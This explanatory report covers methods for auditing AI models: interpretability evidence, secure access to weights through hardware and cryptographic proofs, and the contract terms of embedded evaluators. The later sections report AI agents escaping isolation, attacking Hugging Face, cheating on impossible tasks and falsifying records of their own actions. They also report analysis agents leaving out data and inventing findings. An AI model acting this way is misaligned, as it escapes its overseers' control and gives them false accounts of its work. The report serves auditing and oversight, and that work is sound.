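Another objection is that a tool might just rewrite the text near the token it is reading, which *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls text inversion. The study also gives evidence that this isn't the whole explanation. It applied verbalizers to twelve models that had been fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The word appeared in the readings at 14% to 27% of positions, even though the verbalizers had been trained on the models before fine-tuning. An auditor who receives the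 bank's fine-tuned copy of a public model may therefore be able to use an existing verbalizer, which would reduce the cost.

An auditor can test a tool on facts that she knows but that won't appear unprompted in the model's output. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses English essays by writers with nine different native languages and checks whether the tool's readings reveal each writer's language. Random guessing among the nine would be right about 11% of the time, which gives the auditor a baseline for measuring how much the readings add.

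Comparing two tools can also help, but they may disagree for reasons unrelated to the audited model. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer an auditor's questions about activations. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* found that when an oracle and a verbalizer read the same activation, their answers shared only a minority of concepts. Oracles are also sensitive to wording, and in tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, simply rewording the question shifted their scores by about 10 percentage points. A question like "Is the model aware that this is a test?" also suggests an answer to the oracle, whereas a verbalizer produces its text without being asked a question.

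Text tools are still a good source of leads. Anthropic reports that an AI auditor without access to the training data found a model's planted hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with a verbalizer, compared with under 3% with other tools. But each verbalizer reading requires generating about 500 tokens, so it is impractical to read every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. An audit report should therefore state which tokens the auditor read and how she chose them.

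### Evidence from the wrong case

Correct internal evidence can still mislead if it is irrelevant to the conclusion it is supposed to support. Yoo tested this by having an AI auditor, built on the small open model Qwen 2.5 7B, write reports on 60 passages of AI policy. The auditor wrote one report on each passage under each of ten conditions, for 600 reports in total. It always received the passage and the same instructions, but the evidence supplied with them changed between conditions. The internal evidence came from several tools applied to Gemma 2 2B. In one condition, the evidence belonged to a different passage, and the auditor was not told.

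Human reviewers scored the reports in four of the conditions from 1 to 5. Higher scores are better except in the last column.

| Evidence supplied with the passage | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts and notes from the passage | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
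| Internal evidence from another passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

Of the 60 reports written with evidence from the wrong passage, 39 scored at least 4 for both correctness and misuse. The auditor could read the policy passage, so its conclusions were often right even though the internal evidence it cited was unrelated to them. The auditor warned that the evidence was weak in only 3 of those 39 reports. The number of citations didn't help identify the problem, because reports averaged 9.65 with the wrong evidence and 10.13 with the right evidence.

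The auditor favored evidence with readable labels. It cited 93% of the available entries from sparse autoencoders, which came with short descriptions such as "transparency", but only 3% of the entries from steering tests, which involve altering the model.

The study probably understates the value of internal evidence in other audits. The policy passage contained the answer to each question, so Gemma's activations had little to add, but an audit for hidden motives may have no better source than activations. The package that combined both types also contained about seven times as many items as the extracts alone, so its higher usefulness may come from volume or variety. Yoo used small models and did not test whether human auditors would make the same mistake. The control still takes little enough work to use in a real audit. The team can prepare some draft findings with internal evidence from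 another case, and if reviewers accept those as readily as findings with the correct evidence, the evidence isn't supporting the conclusions.

### Missing pieces and backup mechanisms

An explanation can reproduce most of a model's behaviour and still omit the part an auditor is looking for. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* suggests that destroying 95% of the circuits in a model like GPT-4 could still leave many of its most common predictions roughly right. This is a conjecture, but it shows why a high average score is weak evidence that an explanation is complete. If only 1% of loan applications activate the mechanism that penalises Dockside, an explanation that leaves it out can match the model on the other 99%.

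What a verbalizer reveals also depends on the layer it is trained on. On the model with the planted motive, verbalizers trained just before the middle layer revealed the motive, while those trained two-thirds of the way through mentioned only the resulting habits. An auditor who had read only the later layer could have concluded that the model had some odd habits with no underlying motive.

A model may also have several mechanisms that do the same job. Suppose the model refuses 55% of certain applications when neither of two postcode mechanisms is active, and 70% when either or both are. If both are active, switching off either one alone leaves the refusal rate at 70%, so its measured effect is zero. Switching off both lowers the rate to 55%. The auditor can guard against missing such effects by switching off suspected mechanisms together and by running the test in reverse. Activating either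 mechanism in applications where both are inactive raises the refusal rate to 70%.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found this kind of redundancy in how language models recall facts. They usually had to switch off many neurons, the individual units inside a model's feed-forward blocks, before the model got a fact wrong, because it had several paths to the same answer. So if an intervention doesn't change the answer, an auditor can't rule out the suspected cause without also checking for backup paths.

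### How much readable neurons help

Shone and Dunlap also found that the neurons on those paths generally represented concepts related to the fact. This finding is part of a broader change in how researchers view neurons. For years, many thought neurons were too hard to interpret directly because the same neuron could respond to apparently unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. A popular explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders and similar tools to separate the concepts before studying them.

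*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations built from neurons could be as compact as those built from sparse autoencoders. About 100 neurons were enough to control one grammatical behaviour. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* went further, proposing as a working hypothesis that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition. Shone and Dunlap's results support part of this hypothesis, since a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in no more than about 1% of the cases they sampled.

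Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), who work with Cammarata at the interpretability company Goodfire, tested the idea in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They used the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token to a few specialised blocks called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of what neurons do, and another model used these descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire on a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text. Random text is an easy comparison, so an auditor who needs to distinguish a neuron for poverty from one for ethnicity would have to test the descriptions on much closer cases. Tigges and colleagues also found some neurons that have several unrelated roles.

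*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) replies that these sparsity figures come from a single model. It tests 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% increase in error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. A larger model can therefore need a smaller share of its neurons and still give an auditor about twenty times as many to explain. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that it is also unknown how well the findings carry over to the leading companies' unpublished designs.

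These findings help most with finding a representation and changing it. Neurons are part of the model itself, so the auditor doesn't need a second trained model that could add errors. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Better labels don't solve the problem of backup mechanisms, and they may make auditors more tempted to use irrelevant evidence, since Yoo's auditor overused readable labels.

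Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find behaviours that the fine-tuning had added. The loan auditor could do this if she had the weights of both the bank's model and the public model it came from. She would start with neurons that had changed and that responded to Dockside addresses. She would switch them off, separately and together, and compare the change in refusals with the change from switching off the same number of unrelated neurons.

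## Protecting secrets and weights while auditors work

The bank may refuse to give the auditor its model's weights, as may a developer that has never shown its weights to anyone outside the company. The auditor also has to protect her tests, because a company that learns them can prepare for them.

### What each side can lose

| Possible loss | Access that creates the risk |
|---|---|
| The weights | Reading the weights directly; to a lesser extent, sending enough queries to train an imitation |
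| Trade secrets | Training data, code and design documents; output probabilities, which can reveal the model's dimensions |
| Personal data | Training data, customer records and logs |
| Information useful for misuse | Versions without safeguards, details of the filters, permission to change the weights |
| The secrecy of the auditor's tests | Any arrangement in which the company can see her prompts or her code |

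With support from Google, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, consulted 39 experts on the risks of giving third parties access to AI models. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) rates each kind of access as a high, medium or low risk for each kind of attack. Permission to read a model's internals gets a high rating for theft. Permission to change them gets a medium rating for theft, but a high one for tampering and for bypassing safeguards. Even ordinary queries get a high rating for bypassing safeguards, so a company that offers only a chat window still faces that risk.

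These ratings are expert judgements, and many of the study's examples come from attacks on AI products rather than from audits. In one example that is close to an audit, Meta gave approved outside researchers its LLaMA model in February 2023 without restricting access to the underlying files, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

Activations can also reveal weights. In the usual design, a model computes its scores for the next token by multiplying its final activations by a fixed matrix of weights. If there are 5,120 final activations, someone who has the activations and scores at 5,120 positions with linearly independent activations can solve for the whole matrix, apart from rounding errors. A company can prevent this leak by never returning the final activations and the scores together.

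The risk to the auditor gets less attention. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that outside evaluators usually work through an interface that the developer runs, so the developer could record all their prompts and later train on them. The organisers of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark therefore tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld the fully private set. The paper also cites Volkswagen, whose cars recognised an emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. An AI developer usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout, so it wouldn't need the system to detect the test.

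Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem and define it with sets. *P*<sub>M</sub> is what the model's owner wants to hide, and *R*<sub>E</sub> is what the evaluator needs from the owner. *P*<sub>E</sub> is what the evaluator wants to hide, and *R*<sub>M</sub> is what the owner needs from the evaluator. The problem exists when *P*<sub>M</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>E</sub> and *P*<sub>E</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>M</sub> are both non-empty. In the loan audit, the first overlap might contain the activations. The second might contain evidence that the auditor isn't trying to copy the model, which the company would normally get by reading her queries.

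Hiding the tests from the company can limit what auditors find. After an early outside audit of one of its models, Anthropic concluded that it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a company can give most of this help by telling the evaluator more about the model, without learning the tests. That seems right for tests of hidden behaviour, where a company that knew the tests in advance could spoil the result. When auditors are measuring the most a model can do, the company's advice may be more useful than secrecy.

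### An extended interface

Structured access can limit the company's risk by giving researchers only the access their work requires, through a controlled interface. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) sorts access into five groups: sampling outputs, fine-tuning, inspecting internals, modifying internals, and information about the model and its training. It recommends that developers build a "research API" with output scores, fine-tuning, stable model versions, families of related models and better documentation. Researchers who had earned more trust would get more sensitive access.

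Activations are not on that list of core features. The researchers interviewed disagreed about whether an interface could support work on a model's internals without exposing them. One thought an interface could map where a model processes information without revealing the numbers, while another expected any such interface to reveal much of the architecture.

An interface built for white-box audits would let the auditor submit a prompt, choose a layer and a token, and receive the activations. She could also request an approved intervention, such as subtracting a direction from the activations, and see how the answer changes. This is the most convenient option for exploration because she could adapt each query to the last result. The company would have to build and maintain the interface, but the queries would take about as much computation as ordinary use of the model.

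She has to trust that the company isn't keeping her prompts, that the interface runs the model customers use, and that the activations come from the prompt she sent. The experiments on swapped responses showed how hard a substitution is to detect, even with access to hidden layers. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving every model version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about its design. This would prevent accidental mix-ups between versions, but a dishonest company could still attach the right identifier to the wrong model.

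### The auditor's code on the company's machines

The company can run the auditor's analysis for her instead of giving her the data. Bucknall and Trager describe a proposal for this from OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy tools. The auditor writes her code using mock versions of the model and data, and the company then runs it on the real ones. For example, she might count refusals by postcode in the bank's logs without seeing any customer's record.

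This works for almost any analysis she can specify in advance. The main drawback is the staff time it takes, because the company reviews the code before running it and she can't easily correct mistakes that only show up on real data. The company also learns how her test works from reviewing the code.

The auditor must trust the bank to run the code unchanged, on the right model and on complete records. She can check for missing records by submitting applications through the public service before the audit and then looking for them in the logs. If she planted 50 applications and the bank deleted 10% of its records at random, the chance that all 50 survived would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But a bank with something to hide would delete the embarrassing records, so some of her applications have to produce records that look embarrassing.

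### Secure rooms and isolated hardware

In a secure room on the company's premises, the auditor works at a computer with no outside connection and takes away only what the company has cleared. She can examine the weights and documents directly and follow up on anything odd. This takes staff time on both sides. She still relies on the company to load the deployed model and provide complete records, and her tests stay secret only if the company doesn't monitor the computer.

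Isolated hardware can protect both the developer and the auditor. A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that keeps its contents encrypted and separate, even from the operator. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), the developer and the auditor load the model, the audit code and the test data into such an environment, which runs the test. The hardware then produces a signed record of what ran, called an attestation, and the results go into a public registry. The paper's prototype ran standard benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1.

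The attestation lets outsiders verify that a specific model faced specific test conditions and that nobody changed the results (*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, 2026). They no longer have to trust the auditor's staff or computers, but they do have to trust the chip maker's keys, its firmware and its defences against indirect leaks (Song, *FlashProve-Next*, 2026). noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that NVIDIA's guarantee for its H100 chips excludes sophisticated physical attacks. This exclusion matters if the company under audit owns the machine.

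In Anthropic's design for confidential computing, a keyserver releases the decryption keys only to approved environments, so whoever runs it could approve altered code. Anthropic is exploring keyservers run by independent parties. An auditor should insist on an independent keyserver, because otherwise she would again have to rely on the company.

A company could also have a safer model attested and serve customers a different one. To prevent this, the system that customers use would have to produce attestations for the same weights.

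### Audits by cryptographic proof

With a cryptographic proof, the auditor doesn't have to trust the hardware. The company first publishes a commitment to its weights, a short fingerprint that it can't later match to different weights. It then runs the test and proves that the result came from the committed weights. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing the weights.

Many of these systems turn the calculation into polynomials and check them at random points. Two different polynomials of degree 1,000 can agree at no more than 1,000 points. If the checker picks one of a trillion points at random, a false polynomial has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of passing.

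Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, applied this to training as well as to testing. Their protocol, ZkAudit, has five steps:

1. The company commits to its training data.
2. A public source of random numbers sets the order of the training examples.
3. The company trains the model and proves that it calculated each update correctly.
4. It publishes these proofs with a commitment to the final weights.
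5. An auditor asks for any calculation on the data and weights, and the company returns the result with a proof.

They tested the protocol on a small film recommender and on versions of MobileNet v2, an image classifier with about 3.5 million weights at its standard size. It cost $0.42 to check whether the recommender ranked a film unfairly low using an estimate accurate to within 5 percentage points, and $10.59 using one accurate to within 1 point. The second estimate needs about 25 times as many samples because it is five times as precise. A copyright check on 1,020 training images cost $108. The most expensive audit cost $8,456. It measured how changes to the inputs affected recommendations and required proving the training twice.

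The protocol reveals the model's architecture and doesn't protect against manipulated data. If the bank removes the Dockside complaints before committing to its records, every later proof will be valid for the incomplete set. Bucknall and colleagues add that the company sees the whole audit, so the protocol doesn't keep the tests secret.

Proofs now cover far larger models. The first row of this table gives the time for one training example, and the other rows give times for running a model.

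| System | Model | Reported proving time | Does the proof hide the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZkAudit (2024) | MobileNet v2, about 3.5 million weights | 47.5 to 328.3 seconds for one image, depending on precision | Yes |
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 7 billion | 388 seconds for one run | Yes |
| Sable (November 2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion | 58.8 seconds for one token after a 1,024-token prompt | Yes |

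The zkLLM time comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and the time for FlashProve, Anthropic's system, comes from *Maverick* (2026). As recently as April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable* described zero-knowledge proofs as prohibitive for models with tens of billions of weights. Proofs of training have advanced less. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) handles language models of up to 13 billion weights and takes 130.6 seconds to generate a proof at that size, but that time is for a 512-token challenge, while pre-training can involve trillions of tokens.

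*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. But each proof reveals a little about the weights, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal all of them, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve avoids this leak, but Song reports that proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as processing the prompt normally.

Both systems produce proofs about a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, while companies normally serve models with floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently. On one standard set of texts, Sable's version had the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. The proof therefore applies to the deployed model only if the company serves the whole-number version. Solberg has built software that can serve this version at competitive speeds.

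Song instead proposes checking random samples of the floating-point calculation. If half of the calculation were wrong, the chance of 105 samples all missing the errors would be 1 in 2¹⁰⁵. But at the default settings, a company could skip just under half of the calculation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. The check is therefore good enough to expose a cheap model sold as an expensive one, but not good enough for the loan audit, where a single token can decide whether the applicant gets the money.

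The choice between proofs and hardware also depends on how many results the auditor needs to check. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge audits for occasional checks where nobody wants to trust hardware and others may need to recheck the evidence. For a continuous stream of results, it recommends isolated hardware or sampling instead.

### What the RUSI study recommends

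Hurel and colleagues group their recommendations under three headings. Under the first, a common language, they recommend that developers, evaluators and governments agree on terms for levels of access and state which level each kind of evaluation needs. They offer the AL1 to AL3 scale for this purpose.

The second heading is shared security practice. Evaluators should request only the access they need, and developers should make it hard to extract more. Both should draw on cybersecurity specialists and agree in advance how to report a breach or the discovery of a dangerous capability. The controls include isolated hardware for access to weights, logins that expire automatically, security training, and contracts that require data to be destroyed. The third heading is learning from experience, by sharing incident reports and regularly revising the risk ratings.

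RUSI adds in its summary that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation. Few of the controls are unusual, and most would cost far less than a cryptographic proof. Expiring logins address one of the most widespread risks in the study, an account that still works after the audit ends.

The study's main gap is that none of its seven risk categories covers a developer learning the evaluator's tests. Two of its controls, reviewing session logs and reviewing query patterns, could make this more likely. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary that sees the whole process and tells each side only what it needs to know. The intermediary could keep the logs and open them only if there were signs of theft.

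### Ten thousand private prompts

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a developer's model represents applicants' ethnicity when it decides on loans. She has written 10,000 test applications of 1,024 tokens each, which she hopes to reuse next year, and has trained a probe to read ethnicity from one layer's activations at the last token. If the layer has 5,120 activations per token and each takes two bytes, she needs about 102 megabytes of data. Activations at every token of all 64 layers would take about 6.7 terabytes, and the developer would have much more reason to object to sharing them.

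| Option | What she takes away | Can the company read her prompts? | Main cost | How it could still mislead her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended interface | 102 MB of activations | Yes | Building the interface | Answer with another model |
| Her code on its machines | 10,000 probe scores | Yes | Reviewing her code | Use another model or leave out results |
| Secure room | Cleared notes and scores | Yes, if it monitors the computer | Staff time on both sides | Load another model |
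| Isolated hardware | 10,000 scores and an attestation | No, if the hardware and keyserver are sound | Setting up the environment | Attack the hardware, or serve customers another model |
| Cryptographic proof | 10,000 scores and their proofs | Yes | Days of computing | Serve customers another model |

Isolated hardware fits this audit best because it can hide the prompts from the company and the activations from the auditor. The interface would be better if the auditor were still exploring and didn't yet know which layer to read, but she would then have to replace the prompts she sent with new ones for next year.

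Proofs are possible but slow. At 58.8 seconds each, 10,000 proofs would take one H100 chip nearly seven days. Solberg reports that FlashProve handles about 111 tokens per second when it proves prompts in batches of 24, which would cut the time to about 26 hours. Checking the proofs one at a time, at about 21 seconds each, would take another 58 hours. The developer would also have to extend the system, because the published version proves the model's next token, not a probe's score. With Sable, 19,000 proofs would expose the weights, and a single audit of this size would produce more than half that many.

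She could combine the last two options by running all the prompts on isolated hardware, then choosing 100 at random and asking for proofs of those scores. If the company had substituted another model on 5% of the prompts, she would have a 99.4% chance of catching at least one substitution (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). The company must commit to all 10,000 scores before she chooses, and the hardware must run the same whole-number version of the model as the proofs. The company would learn only 100 of her prompts.

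Suppose the probe does little better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.52, and every proof is valid. The auditor then knows that this model and this probe produced these scores, but not that the model ignores ethnicity. She may have trained the probe on applicants' names when the model infers ethnicity from their addresses, or chosen a layer where the information no longer appears. The proofs would also be valid if all 10,000 invented applicants had the same ethnicity, in which case the test could never have found anything. Before requesting proofs, she should run the probe on a model that someone has trained to use ethnicity and check that the probe detects it.

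## Terms for auditors who work inside AI companies

Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs can show that a company ran an agreed test on an agreed model. The contract between the company and the auditor sets which tests and models are covered, whom the auditor may question and what the auditor may publish. These terms limit what the auditor can conclude, so readers need to know them as well as the results. If a bank lets its auditor examine only the months since it last retrained its model, a clean report is no evidence about earlier loan refusals.

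The terms matter most for embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access to its internal resources. Before 2026, outsiders mostly tested models through an interface or reviewed documents. For a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR relied on internal documents, written answers and interviews with key staff. In June 2026, OpenAI let METR test GPT-5.6 Sol and read its raw reasoning, but METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account.

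*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) dates the first embedded assessment to March 2026. In that assessment, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about. The next assessment followed a serious incident.

### The Hugging Face investigation

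During an OpenAI cybersecurity test in July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited outsiders to study the agents' behavior. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee under contract to METR spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

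OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend them for release?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans for preventing another incident.

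The investigation was also limited to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI has said that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise the company's systems after 13 July. A "no" to any of the seven questions would therefore have applied only to those 18 days.

### How extra days changed the findings

OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. By the end, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They told OpenAI they couldn't draw confident conclusions, partly because they didn't know how complete the set was.

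On a second visit, the investigators tested this by sampling 100 random messages from the agents' message board. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the investigators back a third time and gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. Some were already in the earlier set, so the total came to about 1,300.

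This time the investigators traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to agents in the set. One failure in 100 gives an upper bound of about 4.7%, so agents missing from the set probably wrote less than 5% of the messages. Parts of many transcripts were still missing, and METR estimated that the set covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

The investigators discovered only on their third visit that agents had falsified some of the records. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, the record of an action or its result did not match what had happened. An earlier search had missed this. All the cases they found were small, obvious experiments, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones.

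If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the report would have been based on less than a third of the activity and missed the falsified records. OpenAI deserves credit for extending the visits, but it didn't have to. Auditors should therefore negotiate in advance the right to return and ask for more data. The investigators could request further datasets but couldn't search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves, so they had limited means of checking a transcript against an independent record. For that reason, auditors should also ask for logs that the agents can't access.

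### An AI model read most of the evidence

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators gave most of the analysis to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. They judged that a similar investigation would not have been feasible in that time without this help.

The arrangement had an obvious weakness, because GPT-5.6 Sol also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that the model often accepted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which could make deceptive behaviour look more innocent. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, so the investigators could check only part of their work. The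 investigators didn't catch the model lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

A contract could reduce this problem by letting the auditor run a second model, from another developer, on a random sample of the records. She could then read for herself the passages where the two models disagreed. The company would have to allow the second model into its secure environment, which it may resist.

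### Which causes the investigation could establish

The investigators could reconstruct the order of events fairly well because they could match messages to the agents that wrote and read them. They also gave a plausible answer to the question about the test. Its designers estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to complete in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks looked widely for ways to cheat. Many also wrongly believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts, which gave them a reason to falsify the records.

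This explanation is based on records rather than an experiment. The most direct causal test would be to run the same model in a sealed environment with only solvable tasks, or to tell it that nobody would grade the transcripts, and see whether the cheating declined. The investigators couldn't do this with the research model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident, which was a sensible precaution. OpenAI stated that its own researchers couldn't use the model either.

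The evidence about motives is weaker. An analysis agent read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It classified about 60% of them as mainly wanting information about how the test was graded, but the investigators had no time to check the classifications carefully. The classifications also rely on the agents' own accounts of their reasons. The agents wrote these accounts while acting, which makes them more useful than later explanations, but hint experiments show that written reasoning can leave out something that influenced the model.

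It is still unknown which part of training produced the behaviour. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they accepted assignments from one another. An auditor could begin to test this by comparing checkpoints from before and after that training. But the agreement excluded the question, and OpenAI redacted some information about how it had trained and used the research model.

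### The agreements that followed

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made a similar pledge. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, a non-profit research lab.

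Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give more of the terms. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI and Apollo Research at length. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, quotes Anthropic's terms at length.

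| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it may see | Internal tools, roughly on a par with Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of training changes, monitoring systems | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | A handful of models, at least one of them internal; raw reasoning; selected tests and transcripts; safety documents |
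| For how long | Ongoing, with six people | Four months, with six people | A first phase limited to that run | Six weeks from early December |
| Who pays | No fee, under METR's standard policy | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power | No fee, under METR's standard policy | No fee; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace |
| Who sets the questions | METR assesses risks, incidents and practices | The agreement lists four claims to test | METR, within the selected run | The agreement limits the pilot to OpenAI's internal alignment tests |
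| What the company may withhold from the public | Information in narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Findings during a disclosure period before publication | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| How staff statements count | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo Research needs a formal attestation or independent proof | OpenAI's protocol on staff discussions and attestation | The same OpenAI protocol |

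Goodfire's researchers, by contrast, will study models' internals to help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own staff, and will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but it shouldn't count as an independent check on OpenAI's claims.

Two of the agreements with OpenAI address the largest gap in the August investigation. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and may test checkpoints and set its own priorities. Apollo Research will test whether training rewarded models for subversion, which it defines as undermining the methods that keep them or their successors aligned and under control. It will also test the claims that strong tests don't elicit subversion, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal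 it.

These assessments may still miss models like the one that caused the July incident. OpenAI described it as a research model not intended for production, so a study of the largest training run won't necessarily cover the next such model.

### What the company may remove

When a company can redact a report, it controls how much of the report's reasoning outsiders can check. In the August investigation, the investigators could describe the scope and terms at a high level, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. Their private report contained more than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, and the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. They stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report noted it.

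Anthropic described narrower rights in October. Сизов reports that the company can't veto METR's publications but can require redactions in set categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it finds them justified.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up the company's research, came out three weeks later. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the post, a broader right than the one described in October. The assessment may have come under separate terms. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the evidence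 it could and couldn't discuss.

Readers of that assessment know what METR concluded and that important evidence is missing, but they can't judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion. This matters because METR describes much of the redacted evidence as open to several interpretations. The notice about redactions is still valuable, because without it readers might think they had seen all the evidence.

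Transluce has stricter terms and can't publish any results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could therefore learn of a serious problem in an internal model, and the public report would omit it.

A company can also delay a report. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's seven principles for outside assessors include time to fix what the assessors find before it is published. This is reasonable for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but the contract should set a deadline. The August report's timeline of drafts shows that OpenAI received the first draft on 1 August and published its own account on the same day as METR's.

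### What staff say and what the company attests

Auditors can learn things from talking to staff that no document records. Suppose an OpenAI engineer mentions to Apollo Research that one training stage penalised a model for writing about shortcuts. Apollo Research can't publish this unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo Research can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

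The attestation rule is useful because an attestation puts the company on record, whereas an engineer may be mistaken or know about only one project. If the attestation later proves false, the company can't blame a misunderstood conversation. But the rule also lets the company decide which inconvenient remarks become publishable evidence, unless the auditor has enough access to confirm them herself. In the example, she would need the reward code or the training records. The rule therefore does much more harm when the auditor has limited access to documents.

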